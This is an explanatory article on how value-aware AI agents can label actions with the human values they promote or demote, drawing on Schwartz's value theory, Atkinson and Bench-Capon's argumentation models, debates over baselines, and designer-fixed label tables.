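# Determining which values an autonomous system's actions promote or demote

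## The task of labelling actions with the values they affect

Labelling actions with values means working out which human values each action open to a decision-maker would serve and which it would harm. Artificial intelligence researchers study this task because they want to build value-aware agents, which are programs and robots that consider human values such as security or benevolence, as well as cost and speed, when choosing what to do. Such an agent needs these labels before it acts. *Identifying and Understanding Human Values in Text* (De la Cruz, Karanik and Ossowski, 2026) gives the example of a car buyer who can take a cheap, polluting car or pay more for a cleaner one. A buyer who looked only at price would take the cheap car, but some choose the cleaner one because they care about the environment.

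The two purchases are the actions. A value is a broad standard by which people judge actions and states of the world as desirable, such as protecting nature. An action promotes a value if it serves that value, and demotes it if it harms that value, relative to some baseline such as the state of things before the purchase. A label records how one action affects one value, as a sign, a grade or a number. The buyer's value system is the relative importance the buyer gives each value. An alignment score combines an action's labels with a value system into one number, so that an agent can compare actions.

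A common way to combine them is a weighted sum. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, give each value a weight between 0 and 1, make the weights add up to 1, multiply each value's number by its weight and add the results. With invented labels for the two cars, the sums come out like this:

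| Action | Label: protecting nature | Label: keeping one's money | Score if nature weighs 0.7 and money 0.3 | Score if nature weighs 0.3 and money 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the cheap, polluting car | −1 | +1 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Buy the dearer, clean car | +1 | −1 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

### The step between listing values and ranking them

An agent that buys a car on someone's behalf needs a list of values, a label for each action under each value, and weights for the values, or at least a ranking of them. It can then compute the scores and choose an action by arithmetic.

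Arguments about whose values a machine should follow concern the list of values and their weights. People who agree on both can still disagree about the labels, even labels that look as obvious as those in the table above. Suppose two buyers both give nature a weight of 0.7 and money a weight of 0.3. One accepts the table's labels and buys the clean car, which scores +0.4. The other believes that manufacturing the clean car's battery does more damage than the car's cleaner driving saves, so she labels that car as demoting nature as well as money. Her score for it is −1.0, so she buys the cheap car, which scores −0.4. A questionnaire about how much each buyer cares for nature would not explain their different choices.

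The weights a person gives to values can also change while the labels on actions stay the same. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, mention a person who generally puts freedom above safety but reverses the order during a pandemic. A curfew restricts that person's freedom equally before and after the reversal.

*Acceptable Misalignment* (Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) separates four difficulties in aligning autonomous robots with human values: who may legitimately choose the values, which values to choose, how to cope when values change, and whether engineers can encode or teach values in their full complexity. Labelling falls almost entirely under the fourth. Even if a society agreed unanimously on who should choose the values and which to choose, its robots would still have no way to determine which of two cars serves those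 values.

Liscio and colleagues split what they call value inference into three steps, none of which is dedicated to labelling actions with the values they affect. The steps are value identification (finding which values are relevant in a context), value system estimation (finding how each person prioritises them) and aggregation (finding what consensus a society could draw from the individual priorities). Several later papers have adopted this division. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) sorts earlier research under the same three steps and then works on aggregation, where the methods are already quite refined. One of them has a parameter that adjusts the consensus from utilitarian to egalitarian.

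Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that value inference does not cover value learning, their term for learning from human examples or interaction how well decisions align with values. They add that value learning still has few implementations. An earlier paper from the same group, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), describes the grounding of values, or what a value's name concretely means in a particular domain, as an often overlooked part of value awareness.

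The omission also causes problems within the three steps. Liscio and colleagues want to infer people's priorities from their choices and the reasons they give for them. But an observer can infer a concern for nature from the purchase of a clean car only by already believing that the car is good for nature. In their example, a citizen called Amber takes part in an online consultation on COVID-19 rules, and her software agent finds that the priorities it has estimated for her differ noticeably from society's. They list three possible causes: the list of values does not capture what Amber cares about, the agent has misread her behaviour, or Amber disputes that she differs from society. A wrong label on one of the proposed rules would presumably look like a misreading of Amber's behaviour, and the agent might then "correct" her priorities even though they were already right.

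Designers can build an agent without labels. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues distinguish implicit systems, which learn acceptable behaviour through imitation or teaching, from explicit ones, which represent values and can evaluate an action by them. An implicit system might well buy the clean car for someone whose habits it has copied. But it could not adjust to a customer with other priorities, because it holds one overall preference, with no separate component for nature that it could re-weigh. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues keep one component per value for roughly this reason, arguing that a single reward cannot represent several values at once or capture the differences between people. The argument seems sound for any agent that serves more than one person, and it makes the agent depend on having the right components.

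### The values on the list

Most of the lists in this literature come from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His *Basic Human Values* treats values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. It derives ten values from three requirements of human existence: individuals' biological needs, coordinated social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) later divided the same range into nineteen narrower values.

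| Higher-order group | Value in the list of ten | What it stands for | Values in the list of nineteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independence in thinking and acting | Self-direction–thought, self-direction–action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Novelty, excitement and challenge | Stimulation |
| Shared by openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
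| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Power–dominance, power–resources, face (on the border with security) |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of oneself, one's relationships and society | Security–personal, security–societal |
| Conservation | Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social norms | Conformity–rules, conformity–interpersonal |
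| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for cultural and religious customs | Tradition, humility (on the border with self-transcendence) |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people close to oneself | Benevolence–caring, benevolence–dependability |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Tolerance, and protection of all people and of nature | Universalism–concern, universalism–nature, universalism–tolerance |

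The environmental side of the car purchase fits universalism–nature well. The money side is harder to place because thrift is not on either list. For a rich buyer, the nearest value is probably power–resources, which concerns control of material and social resources. A buyer with no money in the bank might call the saving a matter of personal security.

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values express similar motives, and the further apart two values are, the more their motives conflict. Seeking success for oneself (achievement) tends to get in the way of helping others (benevolence), but it is compatible with seeking authority over them (power). The circle can be summarised by two axes, one running from self-enhancement to self-transcendence and the other from openness to change to conservation. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from samples in 67 nations.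 For the refined version, Schwartz and colleagues surveyed 6,059 people in ten countries. They could distinguish the nineteen values statistically, and the order they found largely matched the expected one. Those were convenience samples, and nearly two thirds of the respondents were university students. The distances around the circle may be unequal, so values on opposite sides are not necessarily the ones that conflict most.

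Schwartz's circle of values describes people's motives, and the effects of an action need not follow it. Schwartz (2022) lists power against universalism among the conflicts that people experience nearly everywhere, but an action that promotes universalism does not always demote power. An expensive clean car that impresses the neighbours serves both nature and its owner's prestige. *Understanding values*, a summary of the theory, says that people do pursue competing values, but through different acts, at different times and in different settings, which is a claim about what people aim at. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, a position paper, is a better guide to the effects of acts. It says that one action can comply with some values and disregard others, each to its own degree, which is a large part of why annotating actions is difficult.

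The main alternative to Schwartz's theory is Moral Foundations Theory, associated with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. It proposes six universal moral values, usually named care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. None of them is specifically about nature, so a labeller would have to classify the polluting car's exhaust under care, as harm to the people who breathe it, or perhaps under sanctity, as a kind of defilement. Liscio and colleagues consider universal lists of basic values too generic for practical applications and prefer values that people define for one context.

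### From social purposes in law to automatic detection

An early version of the labelling question came up in research on legal reasoning. In 1993 Donald Berman and Carole Hafner discussed how a model that decides cases by precedent should handle a case that no precedent settles. According to Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Value-based Argumentation*, Berman and Hafner proposed asking which social purposes would be promoted by a decision for the plaintiff and which by a decision for the defendant, then choosing the decision that better serves society's prevailing values. The car buyer faces the same problem, but with actions instead of decisions.

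Bench-Capon built the idea into a formal model in the early 2000s. He started from Phan Minh Dung's abstract argumentation frameworks, which consist of a set of arguments and a record of which arguments attack which. He added a set of values, a function that assigns to each argument the value it promotes or defends, and a set of audiences, each with its own ordering of the values. An attack succeeds for an audience unless that audience prefers the value of the attacked argument to the value of the attacker. Atkinson and Bench-Capon illustrate this with Sarah, who cannot afford a holiday if she buys a new car. If she prefers the holiday, she can ignore the attack and keep her old car. For Jeremy, a car enthusiast, the same attack succeeds, so he does not take the holiday.

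Given the function and an audience, an efficient algorithm can find the single largest set of arguments that the audience can accept together, as long as no cycle of attacks stays within a single value. But the function is part of the input. Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat choosing the relevant values as part of formulating the problem, and whoever formulates the problem also specifies which value each argument serves. In this basic version, each argument has one value and the function doesn't record harm to values, so the clean car's cost to the buyer would have to appear as a separate argument against buying it.

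McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and found that definitions of value alignment were diverse and often shallow. They observe that AI guidelines too often describe values in unspecific language, so developers must interpret the values for the problem at hand, and their subjective readings may lead to inconsistent results across contexts. In the 2025 preprint of the review, they also judge autonomy to be one of the most prominent sources of concern in the field, partly because people cannot anticipate every situation an autonomous agent may end up in. Developers therefore cannot label in advance every action an agent might take.

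De la Cruz and colleagues treat labelling as a problem in its own right. They say that a central task in value alignment is to determine which values each available action promotes or demotes, and that doing so before the agent acts is a key open issue. According to them, existing models often rely on static schemes that designers derive from value definitions and their own judgement. They argue that these schemes become inadequate when a change of context alters which values an action promotes. They want automatic detection that is "systematic, replicable, and flexible". A systematic method follows a stated procedure. A replicable one gives an action the same labels across repeated runs, different models and different users. A flexible one can label new actions, in new contexts and under other value theories, without being rebuilt. These demands conflict to some extent, since a fixed table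 of labels is perfectly replicable but hardly flexible.

Researchers have proposed four ways to fill in the labels. Designers can fix them in advance, for example by giving the clean car a +1 under universalism–nature. An agent can compute them by predicting the state that each purchase would bring about and grading it against a goal that makes the value concrete. It can learn them from people, for example by asking many of them which of two courses of action fits a given value better. Or a language model can detect them in a written description of each action's purpose and expected consequences, as de la Cruz and colleagues do.

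## What it means for an action to promote or demote a value

A designer who gives buying a clean car a +1 for protecting nature is claiming that the purchase helps protect nature. Whether that is true depends on what the purchase is compared with. A clean car does less damage than a polluting one but more than no car at all, and a buyer who used to cycle makes things worse for nature by buying either. Anyone who produces these labels, by hand or by machine, has to choose a comparison, and the plus or minus sign doesn't show which one they chose.

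Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon, computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, developed a formal answer in a series of papers and revised it as they found cases it could not handle.

### Labels on changes of state

*Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2007) starts from a model of multi-agent systems that Michael Wooldridge and Wiebe van der Hoek published in 2005. The model has a finite set of states, including an initial state, and a set of simple statements, each true or false in each state. Each agent has its own set of actions, and a precondition function gives the states in which the agent may perform each action. A joint action consists of one action from each agent. A transition function, τ, takes a state and a joint action and returns the next state, so in general no agent determines the next state alone.

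Atkinson and Bench-Capon add a set of values for each agent and a valuation function, δ. The function takes the state before, the state after and a value, and it returns a plus if the change promotes the value, a minus if the change demotes it and an equals sign if the change is neutral. For example, δ(q1, q2, safety) = − means that going from state q1 to state q2 demotes safety.

An example with two trains, from *States, goals and values*, a later paper by the same researchers, shows how this works. An eastbound and a westbound train run on separate circular tracks that pass through one narrow tunnel. Each train is away from the tunnel, waiting to enter it or inside it, which gives nine states. At each step a train either moves or idles, so there are four joint actions. If both trains are in the tunnel they crash, and neither can move again. The trains have two values: progress, which moving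 promotes, and safety, which a crash demotes. These are some of the labels from the eastbound train's side:

| State before | Eastbound train | Westbound train | State after | Progress | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both away | Moves | Idles | Eastbound waiting, westbound away | + | = |
| Both waiting | Idles | Idles | Both waiting | = | = |
| Both waiting | Moves | Idles | Eastbound in the tunnel, westbound waiting | + | = |
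| Both waiting | Moves | Moves | Crash in the tunnel | + | − |

From the same waiting state, the eastbound train's move may or may not demote safety, depending on what the westbound train does. The model therefore labels transitions rather than one agent's action.

The labels serve as premises in arguments about what to do. An agent argues that it should perform an action in the present circumstances because the action will bring about new circumstances that achieve a goal and promote a value. Atkinson and Bench-Capon list seventeen critical questions that an opponent can raise against such an argument. One is whether the goal serves the value, and an opponent who raises it denies that δ returns a plus. In a stronger variant, the opponent claims that δ returns a minus. The two objections are easy to confuse in practice, but an action can fail to promote a value without demoting it.

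### Whether a state, a change or an act carries the label

Whether an action promotes or demotes a value depends on the state before it as well as the state after it. Labels should therefore be attached to changes between states, although labelling the states themselves would be simpler. *States, goals and values* points out that reaching a state in which one has $100 promotes wealth only if one had less before. For someone who had $500, reaching the same state demotes wealth.

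Definitions based on changes of state work less well for things that people do for their own sake. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009), in *Action-State Semantics for Practical Reasoning*, note that in their earlier model a transition between two given states affects a value in the same way whichever joint action brings it about. Someone who walks round the block to enjoy the sunshine ends where he began and has no goal beyond the walk, yet the walk promotes enjoyment. They therefore let the valuation function pair a state with either another state or an event, meaning the actions that the agents perform at that moment.

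In *Taking the Long View*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon use a simpler device for the same purpose, a second valuation function called ε, which takes a joint action and a value and returns a plus, minus or equals sign. They illustrate it with Tom, who enjoys fishing, and Dick, who does not. Whichever of them fishes while the other does nothing, the pair end up with fish. The states before and after are the same in both cases, so δ cannot tell them apart. But pleasure is promoted only when Tom fishes, so ε gives that joint action a plus for pleasure.

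They define ε without a state as input, so Tom's fishing promotes pleasure in every state, even when it is hailing. *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning*, a later paper by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, returns to a single function δ that takes the joint action as well as the two states, so the pleasure of fishing can depend on the weather.

The single function has its own drawback, which is that it returns only one sign for each value, even when an action and its result affect that value in opposite ways. Suppose a patient does a painful exercise that leaves her knee more comfortable. With two functions, δ returns a plus for comfort because of the result and ε returns a minus because of the exercise, so the model can generate arguments both for and against the exercise. Whoever writes a single function has to decide in advance whether the pain or the relief counts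 for more.

Many people object to a lie even when it turns out well for everyone. A system that labels only outcomes cannot represent that objection. Neither can a formula that scores predicted states, unless the description of each state also records how the agent reached it.

### The choice of baseline

When the world is changing by itself, we run into problems if we read a plus from δ to mean that the value is better served after the action than before it. That reading is natural because δ takes the state before the action as an input.

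Consider a program that controls the water supply of a wetland during a drought. The wetland has 1,000 nesting birds, and for simplicity the protection of nature consists in how many of them are left after a month. No available action can keep all of them alive. With invented numbers, the program's options look like this under three baselines:

| Action | Birds left | Compared with the state before | Compared with doing nothing | Compared with the best other action |
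|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 400 | −600 | 0 | −500 |
| Release stored water | 700 | −300 | +300 | −200 |
| Buy water from upstream | 900 | −100 | +500 | +200 |

Compared with the state before the action, every option demotes nature. A rule against demoting nature would therefore forbid every option, and a program that considered only whether an option promotes or demotes nature, and not by how much, would have no reason to buy water instead of doing nothing. The opposite error occurs when conditions are already improving. If heavy rain is on its way and the birds are returning, even doing nothing counts as promoting nature.

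Doing nothing is a better baseline for this case, because both water-saving actions then get credit for slowing a decline they cannot stop. The transition system can express this baseline. Wooldridge and van der Hoek require every agent to have the option of doing nothing, and Bench-Capon and Atkinson treat natural events as the actions of an extra agent that stands for the world. A designer can therefore hold the drought fixed, replace the program's action with doing nothing, and compare the two resulting states.

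But if actions are compared with doing nothing, then doing nothing is always neutral. A lifeguard who watches a child drown would have demoted no value, which few people would accept. It can also be unclear what counts as doing nothing. For a self-driving car on a motorway, it could mean holding its speed and direction, cutting the engine, or never having set out. Whether an emergency stop is labelled as promoting or demoting a value would depend on which of these is the baseline.

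Comparing an action with the best alternative handles the case of the lifeguard who could have swum out and did not. In the wetland case, however, releasing the stored water saves 300 birds, yet it gets a negative label simply because a better action was available. If the upstream seller runs out of water, the best alternative is to do nothing, and the label on the release changes from −200 to +300, even though the release itself is the same.

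A chess example in *Taking the Long View*, by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, suggests a solution. A player can force a draw at once by repeating moves, or can unbalance the position, which is exciting but might lose. If he unbalances it and loses, the loss demotes his satisfaction. He also feels regret, which they treat separately because it comes from having passed up the draw. The comparison with a better option therefore gets its own label and does not change the label on satisfaction. They also distinguish among reasons against acting, and regard a reason as relatively weak if the action only forgoes a chance to promote a value. On that approach, releasing the stored water promotes nature but forgoes a chance to promote it further, which seems a fairer description than calling it harm.

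How much the baseline matters depends on whether the labels are signs or numbers. If they are numbers, the state before and doing nothing give the same ranking of the wetland's options, because each baseline subtracts a fixed amount from every option, 1,000 birds in one case and 400 in the other. These two baselines also give the same ranking when an agent adds up weighted labels for several values. The best-other-action baseline can change that ranking, because it subtracts one amount from the best option and a different amount from the rest. If the labels are only signs, the choice of baseline can determine whether an agent regards an action as a rescue or as damage.

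### Promotion as raising a probability

Philosophers have also argued over baselines, though they usually speak of promoting desires. According to the Humean theory of reasons, a person has a reason to do something if doing it would promote the satisfaction of one of her desires. The theory needs an account of promotion that doesn't require success, because a lifeguard has a reason to throw a rope to a swimmer even if the swimmer then fails to catch it. Several philosophers have therefore proposed that to promote an outcome is to make it more probable than it is at some baseline.

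Mark Schroeder, in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), uses as the baseline the probability of the outcome if the person does nothing. Stephen Finlay, in *The Reasons that Matter* (2006), uses the probability if the person does not perform the act. These baselines can give opposite answers. Suppose the swimmer has a 60% chance of survival if the lifeguard throws the rope, 90% if she swims out and 10% if she does nothing. By Schroeder's standard, throwing the rope promotes the rescue, because 60% is more than 10%.

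By Finlay's standard, whether throwing the rope promotes the rescue depends on what the lifeguard would do if she did not throw it. If she would swim out four times in five and otherwise freeze, the swimmer's chance without the rope is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, and throwing the rope makes the rescue less likely. If she would freeze four times in five, the chance is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%, and throwing the rope promotes the rescue. The label therefore depends on her own inclinations. This is nearly circular for a machine that needs labels in order to choose, because it would have to predict its choice before it could compute them.

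Jeff Behrends and Joshua DiPaolo, in *Finlay and Schroeder on Promoting a Desire* (2011), argue that neither account is correct. They object that a person sometimes seems to have a reason to act even though the outcome is just as probable at the baseline. Suppose the lifeguard has two ropes, either of which would certainly save the swimmer, and she is certain to throw one of them. If she doesn't throw the left rope, she will throw the right one, and the swimmer will still survive. By Finlay's standard, throwing the left rope therefore promotes nothing, even though it is the rope that pulls the swimmer out. Schroeder's standard avoids this result with the two ropes, but it gives the same odd result if an automatic net would have saved the swimmer while the lifeguard stood still.

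A defender of the probabilistic view can reply that the lifeguard has a reason to throw a rope but no reason to throw the left one, and that we intuitively conflate the two. In the net case, the defender can simply say that throwing the rope was pointless. Eden Lin defends a probability-raising account in *Simple Probabilistic Promotion* (2018). Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Problems for Pure Probabilism about Promotion* (2015), finds the objection convincing and proposes that an act can also promote a desire by producing a result that fits the desire's content more closely.

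How much the objection matters depends on why one wants the label. Someone who asks afterwards what saved the swimmer wants to know which rope did it, and comparing probabilities does not answer that question. An agent that is about to act mostly needs to know what difference each option makes, and for that purpose the objection matters little. In the case of the two ropes, Finlay's standard labels throwing either rope neutral, but it labels doing nothing a minus because the swimmer would drown, so an agent that avoided the minus would throw a rope.

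Defining promotion as raising an outcome's probability suits outcomes that either happen or don't, such as a rescue. Values such as nature or security can be served to different degrees, so a designer must first choose an outcome to represent the value, such as "at least 700 birds survive". That choice can determine whether an action counts as promoting or demoting the value before anyone estimates a probability.

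### Values that need keeping

Often the best thing an action can do for a value is to leave things as they are. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *States, Goals and Values*, accommodate this by sorting goals into four types, according to whether a statement is true before and after the change. A household robot that serves its owner's security could have goals of every type:

| Type of goal | Before | After | Example |
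|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | False | True | A smoke alarm is in place |
| Remedy | True | False | The gas pipe is leaking |
| Maintenance | True | True | The front door is locked |
| Avoidance | False | False | The kitchen is on fire |

They then replace δ with a set of rules. Each rule has a value, a goal, whether the goal is true before and after the transition, and the resulting sign. For example, a rule might give security a plus if "the gas pipe is leaking" is true before and false after. A transition that no rule covers is neutral. They acknowledge in *Taking the Long View* that their original argument scheme dealt only with achieving something, removing something and the worth of the act itself.

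When both trains are waiting, maintenance and avoidance goals give each train an argument for idling, because idling prevents a crash and so promotes safety. The safety entry in the second row of the table of train moves therefore changes from an equals sign to a plus. If both trains prefer safety to progress, they wait forever.

Since nothing has changed, that plus makes sense only because a crash was possible. When the westbound train is away from the tunnel, the eastbound train protects nobody by idling. A plus for maintenance therefore depends on a comparison with what might have happened otherwise, which a rule based only on the states before and after leaves out. Under such a rule, the household robot would promote security by humming a tune while the front door stayed locked. A designer could prevent this by requiring that the door would have been open under some other available action,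 but this brings back the problem of choosing a baseline.

The rules have a clear advantage over a bare list of signs because people can argue about them. *States, goals and values* describes Mary and Jane, who are each offered a job in Australia that would make them rich and famous but take them away from their partners. They share values, including money and happiness. Jane's rule for happiness depends on success, so moving promotes her happiness, while Mary's depends on whether she and her partner live apart, so the same move demotes hers. Each can put her rule to the other and ask whether she has overlooked something.

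Even if they persuade each other that both rules are right, they still need to rank the rules, because moving would then both promote and demote happiness. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest that the ranking could come from loss aversion, people's tendency to care more about avoiding losses than about making gains. Rules for maintenance and avoidance would then come before rules for achievement and remedy, and both women would stay. Loss aversion may describe how many people decide, but that is a weak argument for building it into an agent, since psychologists also use it to explain why people choose differently when someone merely rewords the options.

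### Signs and degrees

A sign shows the direction of an effect but not its size. Compared with doing nothing, releasing the stored water and buying water from upstream both get a plus for nature, though one saves 300 birds and the other 500. Atkinson and Bench-Capon mention in a footnote to *Taking the Long View* that both valuation functions could return numbers instead of signs, but they do not develop the idea there. Numbers need a unit, which is harder to find for tradition or self-direction than for birds.

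Whether gaining more of something promotes a value can depend on how much the agent already has. *States, goals and values* distinguishes maximisers, who always want more, from satisficers, who want more only until they reach a threshold. Its example is a worker who earns 10 an hour and is choosing how many hours to work. If she is a maximiser of money, every extra hour promotes the value and every hour less demotes it. If she is a satisficer, extra income promotes the value only if she is below her threshold, and a cut demotes it only if it takes her below that threshold.

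Suppose the satisficer earns 10 an hour and her threshold is 75 a day. If she already works eight hours and earns 80, a ninth hour is neutral for money. Cutting her day from ten hours to eight is also neutral, because her income falls from 100 to 80 and stays above the threshold. Cutting it from eight hours to seven demotes money, because her income falls to 70, even though she loses only half as much as in the previous cut. A labeller who assumed that she was a maximiser would mark the ninth hour as promoting money and both cuts as demoting it, so only the last label would be right.

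Signs can also leave out how an effect comes about. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest that one could rank reasons by how an action affects a value, separately from how much the agent cares about that value. The reason against an action is stronger if the action makes a loss inevitable than if it only exposes the agent to a loss on the next move, which the agent may still be able to avoid. They left this ranking for future work. It would be most useful when an agent has to choose between two actions that affect the same value, because an ordering of values doesn't help with that choice.

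### Uncertain outcomes and the actions of others

The original model covered only one step ahead. In *Taking the Long View*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon add terms for an action's effects on later steps. An action ensures a statement if the statement will always be true from then on, and prevents it if it will always be false. An action enables a statement if the statement is false now and after the action but can become true on the following move. It risks losing a statement if the statement is true now and after the action but can become false on the following move.

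The chess example shows why it matters how far ahead we look. Besides forcing the draw or unbalancing the position, the player can make a safe move that keeps the draw available and gives his opponent a chance to go wrong. If we consider only the next state, the safe move gets just a minus for wasting time. If we look one step further, it enables a win without risking a loss. Unbalancing the position also enables a win, but it risks both dissatisfaction and regret. Atkinson and Bench-Capon say that the choice then depends on how the player ranks these values and how confident he is of outplaying his opponent.

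"Enables" and "risks" mean only that something can happen, so a one-in-a-million risk and an even chance get the same label. Someone who has probabilities can be more precise, but they still have to decide what the label should summarise. Suppose that releasing the wetland's stored water has a 90% chance of leaving 700 birds and a 10% chance of breaking the old dam, which would leave none. The expected number of survivors is 630, compared with 400 if the program does nothing, so on average the release promotes the protection of nature. It also makes it more likely that at least 700 birds survive. But it raises the probability of losing the whole colony from zero to 10%. If people mainly want the program to keep the colony from dying out, the release demotes the value.

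Other agents add further uncertainty. An argument in the original scheme needs only one joint action that contains the agent's own action and promotes the value. The eastbound train can therefore argue for entering the tunnel by assuming that the westbound train will idle. The last of the seventeen critical questions, whether the other agent is guaranteed to play its part, challenges this assumption. Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain that a full answer requires knowing how every other agent sees the situation and ranks its values, including what the agents assume about one another.

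*Taking Account of the Actions of Others* tries to do without this knowledge. It considers all the actions the others might take, borrows from expected utility theory, and uses only the beliefs and preferences of the agent doing the reasoning. One of its test cases is the Ultimatum Game, in which one player receives a sum of money and offers part of it to another. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. A purely self-interested second player would accept any amount, but real players very often refuse the smallest offers.

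The first player's own gain therefore depends on the other's reaction. As an example with invented probabilities, suppose she has 100 to divide. If she offers 1 and expects a 30% chance of acceptance, her expected gain is 29.7. If she offers 40 and expects a 95% chance, her expected gain is 57. The more generous offer does more for both players' wealth. A labeller who looked only at the amounts and ignored how the other player might react would have labelled it a sacrifice.

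Knowing how another agent labels its actions can also help. In the train example, Atkinson and Bench-Capon let the eastbound train adopt a stricter rule, under which moving promotes progress only when the train is sure that moving is safe. If the westbound train knows about this rule, it can work out that the eastbound train has no argument for entering the tunnel while the westbound train is still waiting. The westbound train can then enter first, because doing so no longer puts safety at risk. If it doesn't know about the rule, the trains remain deadlocked.

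## The case for labels fixed by designers

The simplest way to give an agent its labels is to write them down before it runs. Designers, perhaps with the help of ethics experts, fill in every cell of a table with a row for each action and a column for each value. To choose an action, the agent looks up the rows for its available actions and picks the action with the highest alignment score. The agent doesn't have to choose the baseline or the concrete meaning of each value, because the designers do so when they fill in the table.

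### A prepared list for the prisoner's dilemma

Karanik, Billhardt and colleagues (2024), in *On the relevance of value system structure for automated value-aligned decision-making*, describe a decision model in which the agent receives the labels as a prepared list. The model accounts for how much each value matters to the agent, how much each action promotes each value, and how the values interact. Its main novelty is modelling these interactions with the Choquet integral, which can give two values together more or less weight than the sum of their separate weights.

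Karanik and colleagues illustrate the model with the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets none. The game suits a prepared list because it has only two actions, so a list covering all ten of Schwartz's values needs only twenty labels.

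A designer could support some of those labels with evidence about how people play. Lönnqvist, Wichardt and colleagues analysed 41 samples, totalling 1,289 participants, from games played for real money and found that personal values, universalism in particular, predicted cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. *To compete or to cooperate?* reports a related game in which people who cared more about universalism and benevolence contributed more, while people who cared more about power, achievement and hedonism contributed less. A designer might therefore give cooperating a plus for universalism and defecting a plus for achievement.

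But these findings concern the values that motivate a choice, and a choice can fail to serve the value that motivated it. Suppose points measure achievement, and the opponent cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds, a player who always defects gets 14 points, 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, while a player who always cooperates gets 30. The plus for defecting is therefore right if the game lasts one round but wrong if it lasts ten. Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, use the same game but treat values as preferences over states of the world, so they don't need to label the moves.

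### Separate labels for acting and not acting

*Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) uses labels one step earlier, when a policymaker chooses norms (obligations, permissions and prohibitions) for a society of people or software agents. The agents then follow the norms and need not consult the labels.

Each value v has two value judgement functions, α⁺ and α⁻. For a given action, α⁺ measures how praiseworthy it is, according to v, to perform the action, and α⁻ measures how praiseworthy it is to skip it. Both return a number from −1 to 1, positive for promotion and negative for demotion. The two numbers must satisfy α⁺(a) · α⁻(a) ≤ 0, so performing and skipping an action cannot both be praiseworthy or both be blameworthy.

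Because skipping an action has its own rating, doing nothing need not count as neutral. For the lifeguard who watches a child drown, a designer can rate skipping the rescue −1 for benevolence. The two ratings also need not be opposites, since giving to charity can be praiseworthy even if not giving isn't blameworthy.

Serramia and colleagues work through a game in which agents walk between two points and come across garbage. An agent can kick it aside or carry it to a bin. The values are civility and timeliness. Each action includes the conditions under which it is possible, so cleaning up garbage that blocks the way and cleaning up all garbage in sight have separate rows:

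| Action | Civility: perform | Civility: skip | Timeliness: perform | Timeliness: skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up garbage in the way | 0.8 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clean up all garbage in sight | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Kick garbage out of the way | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

They rate skipping the cleaning as neutral for civility because the garbage doesn't belong to the agent. They rate kicking it as uncivil because the garbage could spill, block someone else's path or hurt them.

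A norm's effect on a value follows from the ratings of the action it regulates. An obligation has an effect of (α⁺ − α⁻)/2, and a prohibition has the opposite effect. A permission's effect is the obligation's effect multiplied by a fraction between 0 and 1, which the policymaker chooses. For example, an obligation to clean up garbage that is in the way has an effect of (0.8 − 0)/2 = 0.4 on civility and (−0.5 − 0.5)/2 = −0.5 on timeliness.

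In the example, civility has a weight of 2, timeliness has a weight of 1, and permissions count as much as obligations. The three candidate norms then score as follows:

| Norm | Civility | Timeliness | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents must clean up garbage in their way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Agents must clean up all garbage in sight | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Agents may kick garbage out of their way | −1 | 1 | −1 |

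Any two of these norms are either incompatible or redundant, so only one can be in force, and the policymaker should choose the first. For a longer list, standard optimisation software can search for the compatible set with the highest total.

### The advantages of a written table

If someone asks why the agents leave so much garbage beside the path, the policymaker can trace this behavior to the second norm's score of 0, and that score to the −1 that cleaning up everything gets for timeliness.

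A critic can also dispute a number and check whether changing it would alter the decision. She might say that walking past garbage is uncivil no matter who dropped it, and rate skipping the cleaning at −0.4 in both rows. The first norm's score then rises to 0.7 and the second's to 0.4, so the policymaker would still choose the first.

If there are few actions and values, designers can check every label, and every choice that follows from it, before any agent acts. A program can catch some mistakes, such as an action rated praiseworthy both to perform and to skip, but it cannot determine whether a consistent label is true. Once someone corrects a false label in a table, though, it stays corrected.

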